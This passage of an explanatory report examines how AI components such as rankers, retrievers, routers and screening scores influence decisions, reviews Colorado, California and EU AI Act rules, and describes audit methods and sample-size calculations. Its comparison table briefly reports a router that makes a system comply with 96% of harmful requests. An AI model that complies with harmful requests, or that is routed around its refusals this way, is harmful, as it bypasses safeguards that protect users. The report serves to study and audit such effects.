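An organisation that uses the technology must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain within 30 days what role the technology played. To explain this honestly, it needs to know roughly how much the output mattered, but the Colorado General Assembly did not prescribe a way to find out. The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 and may set standards for describing the technology's role.

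The law is due to take effect on the same day. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it replaces Colorado's broader 2024 AI law, which the state repealed before using it, and a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law.

California's privacy regulations use a narrower test. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that the final version excludes decisions with human involvement. To count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change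 the decision. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The participants in the hiring experiment would probably have met California's standard for human involvement, since they could read every résumé and ignore the AI. The regulations would then not have covered the AI's recommendations, even though these clearly swayed the participants. An applicant might have a better claim if a low grade meant that nobody read their file.

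### Intended purpose and actual influence

A provider can use the EU exemption without measuring how much its system influences decisions. Its assessment has to describe the system's intended purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets and why it doesn't profile people. The European Commission doesn't consider a separate risk assessment necessary, but it wants authorities to read the four conditions narrowly.

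But the Commission also relies on a demanding definition in the Act's preamble, which says that a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and thereby on its outcome. Taken literally, this means the component effect must be zero. Search tools can easily fail that standard, since the order of results alone can sway both AI agents and people.

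If a legal search tool for benefits officials ranks a repealed rule first, an official might refuse a valid claim, even though the tool never evaluated the claim. Under the draft, the tool could still count as preparatory because it supplies general information.

The European Commission determines whether a task is preparatory by looking at its role and how close it is to the final decision. But closeness is a poor guide to influence. The last stage mattered most in the photo-captioning system, while retrieval, an early stage, mattered most for newer models in the tests on long documents.

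Even accurate sorting by plain facts can affect outcomes, because it may determine whether a strict or a lenient officer handles a file. The Commission also suggests that software which flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant could be exempt. A wrong flag would delay the application, and some applicants need a quick decision.

Canada's work permit tools would probably fall outside the Act for another reason. According to the European Commission, the Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Rules written entirely by staff are unlikely to meet that definition, though they can change who gets a full review just as much as a trained model can.

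The social media experiments show most clearly that a system's effect can differ from its intended purpose. The high-risk list includes AI intended to influence elections. X's feed ranker shifted some users' political attitudes in an experiment, but X presents it as a way to choose posts, so the shift would presumably not make it high-risk. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

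### Legal certainty and its price

Classifying systems by purpose has advantages. A provider knows what its product is for before selling it, but the product's influence depends on customers the provider may never meet. That influence can also change while the product stays the same, as it did in the mock shop when the buyer's AI model was replaced.

If the law depended on measured influence, a product could become high-risk because of something its customers did, which its provider would struggle to plan for. Experiments with officials or recruiters are also expensive, especially for a small company selling a simple tool like a duplicate finder.

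When determining a system's purpose, the European Commission would disregard a line in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses if the provider's sales materials promote those uses. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission must delete any of the four conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection.

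But the people best placed to gather such evidence have little reason to do so. A provider saves money by concluding that its tool is exempt, and it doesn't have to test that conclusion. Exempt tools also don't have to undergo the bias checks that might have revealed a problem. Organisations that use them don't have to make the fundamental rights assessment that the Act will require of some users of high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is now drafting a template for this assessment. A misclassified tool could operate for years before an authority asks to see the provider's reasoning.

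Lawmakers could keep the present conditions and still require some measurement from providers that call their tools procedural or preparatory. For a duplicate finder, it might be enough to check a few hundred past files for documents wrongly marked as duplicates. For a tool that finds legal provisions for officials, the provider would need to compare the officials' decisions with and without it. That comparison would cost more, but the influence of such a tool is also much harder to judge from a description of its purpose.

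## What the cases share and how to audit such components

The table compares the components from the earlier sections. It omits the EU test because a legal definition has no component effect to measure.

| Component | What it controls | Measured effect | Could the decider correct it? | Did the effect outlast the component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranker on X | Which posts people see, and in what order | Policy and news attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Partly, by reading elsewhere | Apparently yes |
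| Shop's product list | Position of eight products | One model's chance of choosing a product rises from 4.5% to 22% | Yes, the agent saw all eight | Not tested |
| Embedding model in a chatbot | Which document the language model reads | System's political bias changes by roughly 0.1 to 1.0 times as much as the retriever's | Partly | Not tested |
| Retriever for search agents | What each query returns | GPT-5 answers 70% of questions correctly instead of 56% | Partly, by searching again | Not tested |
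| Order of search results | Which document comes first | Claude Opus 5 gives the wrong name in 30.5% of runs instead of 4.5% | Yes, by opening both documents | Not tested |
| Router | Which model answers | System complies with 96% of harmful requests instead of none | Only if the weaker model refuses | Not tested |
| US care score | Which patients doctors consider | Black patients are 17.7% of those flagged, against 46.5% in a simulation without the health gap | Partly, but doctors changed little | Not tested |
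| Mammogram score and marks | How many radiologists read a scan, and where they look | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 | Yes, a radiologist read every scan | Not tested |
| Hiring recommendations | Which candidates stand out | People prefer the favoured group up to 90% of the time | Yes, people saw every résumé | Not tested |

The effects are measured in different units and against different reference versions, so the table can't rank the components. It does show how little anyone knows about persistence, and that those who can correct a component don't always do so. The shopping agents and the people in the hiring experiment saw every option, yet position and recommendations still swayed them.

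### Conditions that increase a component's influence

A decision-maker cannot choose an item it never receives, so excluding an item should matter more than ranking it low. Vuong and colleagues tested an agent with parts of its search system removed. It answered 4.6% of questions correctly without the document collection, 62.6% with a basic embedding search, and 70.8% when a reranker was added. Access to the documents therefore added 58 points, and reranking added about 8. However, the comparison is biased towards a larger effect for exclusion, because its baseline has no documents at all. The reranker also changes which passages the agent sees, so its 8 points may not reflect order alone.

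Letting more documents through doesn't always help. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two agents received a wrong hint and then searched with either five or 20 results per query. With 20 results, their searches returned 8.6 percentage points more of the pages containing the answer (95% interval 3.4 to 14.0). Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (−5.0 to 6.0), though the interval leaves room for a modest gain, and the agents opened a page containing the answer no more often than with five results. Excluding documents limits how well the model that receives them can do, but letting more through does little if that model isn't reading what it already has.

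A component also has more influence when it is harder to search further. GPT-5 could make up for much of a weak retriever's disadvantage by searching repeatedly, but a recruiter with 300 applications can't. Much of the benefit of searching again comes fairly early. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted only what six agents had found in their first 20 searches, the agents kept 86–92% of their accuracy, and with 40 searches they kept at least 97%. A scaffold that allows only two or three searches is much more restrictive than either of these limits.

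Low effort by the decider has a less consistent effect. Shopping agents were more sensitive to position when they reasoned less. But Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at three levels of effort with two retrievers, and the gap between the retrievers hardly changed:

| Reasoning effort | Searches per question | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embedding model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
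| Low | 2 | 9.5% | 24.9% | 15.4 points | 2.6 |
| Medium | 10 | 23.7% | 37.6% | 13.9 points | 1.6 |
| High | 19 | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 points | 1.5 |

At low effort, the retriever looks more important if the difference it makes is measured as a ratio, but not if it is measured in points. An agent that barely searches gets little from a good retriever, and with the smaller gpt-oss-20b the difference was smallest at low effort (9.3 points, against 13.5 at the other two levels).

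The evidence on feedback over time comes from one case, in which X's ranker led people to follow certain accounts. Other components could create similar feedback, for instance if an employer trained its screening software on people the software had helped it hire, but none of the experiments here tested for feedback in other components.

When many decision-makers share a component, it needn't affect any one decision more than a separate component would, but the same people lose everywhere, as the example of ten employers sharing a score showed. That conclusion comes from arithmetic, since nobody has measured how often real employers' scores agree. Sharing has one advantage for an auditor, because a single repair reaches every decision-maker.

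How similar the options are may matter as much as any of these conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 never missed a 10% discount, but Besbes and colleagues found that it missed the better product 28.7% of the time when the only difference was an extra 0.1 in the customer rating.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Auditors can't establish that a system is fair by testing each component separately. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that components that are each fair can form an unfair system, and that a fair system can be built from components that look unfair on their own.

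One of their examples has two groups of applicants. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half always pass and half have a 50% chance, so the group's average is also 75%. An auditor comparing the groups' pass rates would find no difference. Now let everyone take the test twice, with independent results:

| Group | Passes one test | Passes at least one of two | Passes both |
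|---|---|---|---|
| A (half at 100%, half at 50%) | 75% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| B (all at 75%) | 75% | 93.75% | 56.25% |

Group B is ahead by 6.25 points if applicants need one acceptance from two employers, but group A is ahead by the same margin if they have to pass a screening and then an interview. The test is identical in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from its results alone which group the system will favour.

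Dwork and Ilvento regard the first gap as partly a technicality, because taking the better of two results brings everyone's chances closer together. Requiring two passes moves them further apart, so the difference between people with a 100% and a 75% chance grows from 25 points to almost 44.

Pipelines create another problem when a later stage compares people only with the others who passed the earlier one. Suppose a tool shortlists two candidates for each job, and the employer always hires the stronger one. Ana and Ben are equally good, and each appears on half of the shortlists, but the tool always pairs Ana with someone weaker and Ben with someone stronger. Ana then gets half of the jobs and Ben gets none, even though the tool shortlists them equally often and every employer picks the better candidate.

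*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that such gaps can be arbitrarily large with only two stages. They can arise unintentionally, for example if a company puts an experienced mentor on the same team as every minority employee and then promotes each team's best performer, who will usually be the mentor. Similarly, the chance that a product in a search result sells depends on which rivals the retriever returns with it.

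Biases at different stages can also cancel out. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company that interviews 20 of 100 equally qualified applicants and hires two. Ninety of the applicants are from a majority group and 10 are from a minority. If minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview but a third as likely to be hired after one, the company can expect to hire 1.8 majority applicants and 0.2 minority applicants, in proportion to the applicant pool. An auditor who examined either stage alone would report a severe bias.

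The cancellation assumes that the interview stage judges people by what matters for the job. A good candidate with a badly written résumé breaks that assumption. Bower and colleagues also point out that a later stage may be unable to correct an earlier one, because if only one or two minority applicants get an interview, hiring all of them may still not be enough.

The problem also occurs in practice, as in the question-answering system that Park and colleagues studied. On eight of nine topics, the retriever was better at finding the article about the woman than the one about the man, but the complete system still favoured the man on four topics. Balancing the top documents by gender raised the average disparity from 1.69 to 1.93 percentage points on one dataset and lowered it from 1.56 to 1.12 on another.

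Testing only the complete system isn't enough either. It can reveal an unfair result, but as Dwork and colleagues note, it doesn't show how to design a particular component. An audit therefore has to change components inside the working system and measure how the final outcome changes.

### List the components and keep the right logs

An audit starts with a list of everything that filters, orders or routes a case before the decider sees it. Besides the retriever and ranker, the list includes settings that are easier to miss, such as the number of results, the length at which the software cuts off a document, or the usage limit that moves someone to a smaller model. For each entry, the auditor should note how many items it removes and whether the decider can get them back.

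The operator then needs logs that go beyond what the decider received. A useful record contains:

- all the candidates, including those the component dropped;
- their scores and final order;
- the probability with which each could have been selected, if the component uses any randomness;
- the versions of the component and the decider;
- what the decider opened, what it chose and what happened afterwards.

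The probabilities make inverse-probability weighting possible, but as Xiao and colleagues proved, measuring a search tool's own effect requires changing the tool.

### Replay cases with a reference component

The simplest intervention is to rerun past cases with a reference version of one component and compare the outcomes. If the decider is a language model, this needs no users and puts nobody at risk, though an agent has to rerun its whole search. A person can't judge the same case afresh a second time, so human deciders need random assignment instead.

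Replay also shows which cases to examine more closely. If the two versions give the decider the same items in the same order in 90% of cases, any difference in outcomes beyond the decider's own randomness must come from the other 10%.

An auditor who uses replay to pick the best of several components should test the winner again on new cases. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) examines this problem for routers meant to save money. Across 19 families of tasks, the router that won the audit went into use and then failed in about 30% of trials, probably because the cheapest router to pass is often one that was lucky in the sample. A more cautious selection rule cut the failure rate to less than 1% and still put a router into use nearly as often.

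### Randomise the order

To measure the position effect, the auditor can show each slate in every rotation, as the studies of tools and source websites did. Reversing each slate takes fewer runs, but it can miss a preference for the middle positions.

Fully shuffling the items is reasonable in a mock shop, but on a live service it would sometimes put a useless result first. Swapping neighbouring items for a small share of users does less damage, because the ranker presumably scored them almost equally. However, this measures only the difference between adjacent positions.

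### Outcomes nobody sees

Logs from a triage or screening tool usually record what happened to the cases the tool let through, but almost nothing about what happened to the rest. For example, an employer learns how its new staff perform, but not how the applicants it never interviewed would have performed.

Suppose a tool receives 10,000 files and passes on 1,000, of which 300 deserve approval. If 1% of the other 9,000 also deserve it, the tool has missed 90 and passed on 77% of the deserving files. If 5% do, it has missed 450 and passed on only 40%. The employer's or agency's records would look the same in both cases.

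The remedy is to send a random sample of screened-out cases to the decider as if the tool had passed them on. In this example, a sample of 450 would contain four or five deserving files in the first situation and 22 or 23 in the second. If a random sample of 300 contains none, the true share of deserving files among those screened out is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is then roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

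Whoever decides the cases shouldn't know which ones come from the sample, because an officer who knows that the software rejected a file may look for reasons to agree. The auditor can sample more heavily near the cut-off, where mistakes are more likely, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the analysis adjusts for the unequal chances.

The decider can also be wrong. If recruiters share the software's bias, they will reject the sampled applicants too, and the tool will appear accurate. Where possible, the audit should use an outcome that doesn't depend on the decider. The Swedish mammography trial did this by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Job applicants have no such outcome unless somebody hires them.

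### Change the component and the decider together

Because a component's effect depends on the decider, the auditor should run all four combinations of two components and two deciders. Using Chen and colleagues' results, the better retriever raised GPT-4.1's score from 14.6% to 35.4%, a gain of 20.8 points, and GPT-5's from 55.9% to 70.1%, a gain of 14.2. The interaction is the difference between the gains:

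interaction = 14.2 − 20.8 = −6.6 points

The retriever adds fewer points to the score of the stronger model, GPT-5, than to GPT-4.1's, but it removes a larger share of GPT-5's errors (32%, compared with 24%). An auditor should report all four scores, even if a customer or court wants a single share for each component, which the Shapley average would provide.

The same tests have to be run again after an update to either part. *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,474 pairs of requests before and after adding a reranker that uses links between passages. The overall rate of fairness violations changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the smallest of the three language models got significantly worse, which the overall rate did not show. Saving a set of test cases makes such checks easy to repeat.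 Some of the cases should be new each time, or developers may gradually tune the system to the test.

### How many cases a test needs

Small samples can miss serious problems. Suppose the system fails on 2% of cases with the reference component, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 3%. The number of cases needed with each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

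where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.03. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 3,800 cases per version, or 7,600 in all. Detecting a rise to 2.5% would take about 13,800 per version, while a rise to 12% would show up with roughly 100.

Replaying each case with both versions can reduce the number of cases needed, because each case serves as its own comparison. If the new component causes failures in 1.5% of cases and prevents them in 0.5%, the net rise is again one percentage point, but about 1,600 cases are enough.

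Detecting the same rise within a group that makes up a tenth of all cases requires about 38,000 cases per version, unless the auditor oversamples that group. Detecting a one-point interaction requires about four times as many cases in total as detecting a simple effect of that size.

The formula also assumes cases are independent. We learn less about officers in general from a thousand decisions by five officers than from a thousand decisions by 500. Xiao and colleagues had 1,200 runs of a research agent but only 200 questions, so they kept all runs of the same question together when calculating confidence intervals.

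### What outsiders can do

An operator can carry out every step above. A researcher, journalist or rejected applicant usually sees only the final output and can't replace anything.

Paired test queries are the most widely available audit method. The tester sends two requests that differ in one detail that shouldn't matter and compares the results. Oliveira and colleagues did this with 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation and age. About a third of the violations they found began in the retriever, and race accounted for nearly half of all violations.

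They could trace violations to the retriever because they ran the system themselves. An outsider can do something similar if a chatbot shows its sources. The overlap between two lists of sources is

overlap = number of sources in both lists / number of different sources in either list

Two lists of five that share three sources have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. The tester should also send the identical request twice, because some chatbots return different sources each time. Some differences are fair. For example, a question about screening for prostate cancer should bring up different pages for men of 30 and 60.

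Some outsiders can run real experiments, as in the two studies of X's feed, but they need to recruit many people. For the seven-week study by Gauthier and colleagues, YouGov contacted 13,265 people, and 4,965 finished it. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7%, compared with 20.9%), so the researchers had to check whether this biased the results. The method also works only while X lets users choose between feeds.

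When outsiders can't access the real component, they can build a substitute, as Besbes and colleagues did with their mock shop. This let them measure how an actual shopping agent responds to a product's position, but not which products a particular shop puts first.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as effects on elections, or measures to reduce them. A national regulator decides on each request, and the company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

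Researchers can use this route to request data about recommendations and about experiments the platform has already run, which might contain the comparison they need. But the Act doesn't let them change the ranker for a random group of users. It also doesn't cover a hospital's triage score, a visa office's sorting tool or most hiring software, where the people affected have the fewest other ways to find out what happened.

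### Cost, harm and the choice of reference

The money and time an audit requires depend mainly on the decider. GPT-4 cost 3.2 cents a question in the routing study, so 7,600 test cases would cost about $240. If an immigration officer needed 20 minutes for each file, the same test would take more than 2,500 hours. For human deciders, it makes sense to replay the component first and have people review only the cases where the two versions disagree. Even so, a small organisation may be able to detect only large effects.

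Random exposure can hurt people. Sending a screened-out file to an officer probably helps that applicant, but everyone else waits a little longer. Randomly sending a request about self-harm to a weaker model would be much harder to justify. In such cases, the operator can run the other model in the background and show its answer only to reviewers. This protects users, but the operator doesn't learn how they would have reacted to that answer. Studies on live users also need ethical review, which the X experiment had, and a rule for stopping early, which the mammography trial had.

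Refusing to randomise has risks too, because a tool that wrongly screens people out will keep doing so unnoticed. A reasonable compromise is to randomise most often near the tool's cut-off score, but also to include a few people with very low scores, because the auditor would otherwise learn little about them.

The reference component is harder to choose, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that BM25, a common baseline, did badly on long documents partly because of its settings. With settings meant for such documents, BM25 retrieved 76.8% more of the evidence and the agent's accuracy rose by 71.0%, both in relative terms. In Chen and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b at high effort scored 21.1% with BM25 and 34.6% with the embedding model. If the same accuracy gain carried over to that setup, the embedding model's lead would disappear.

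A retriever's effect can also depend on the size of the document collection. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million, keeping the retrievers and language model the same, the embedding model's advantage over BM25 for Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. An audit on a small test collection may therefore misjudge a component's effect in the full system.

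No single reference suits every purpose. Comparing a component with its previous version shows what an update changed, and comparing a ranker with a simple rule such as chronological order shows what the ranker adds. The best reference for measuring exclusion is a slate containing everything the decider needs. With such a slate, even Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of Chen and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 10.4% when it had to search. Auditors should name their reference before seeing any results, because a company that can choose afterwards will be tempted to pick one that makes its component look harmless.
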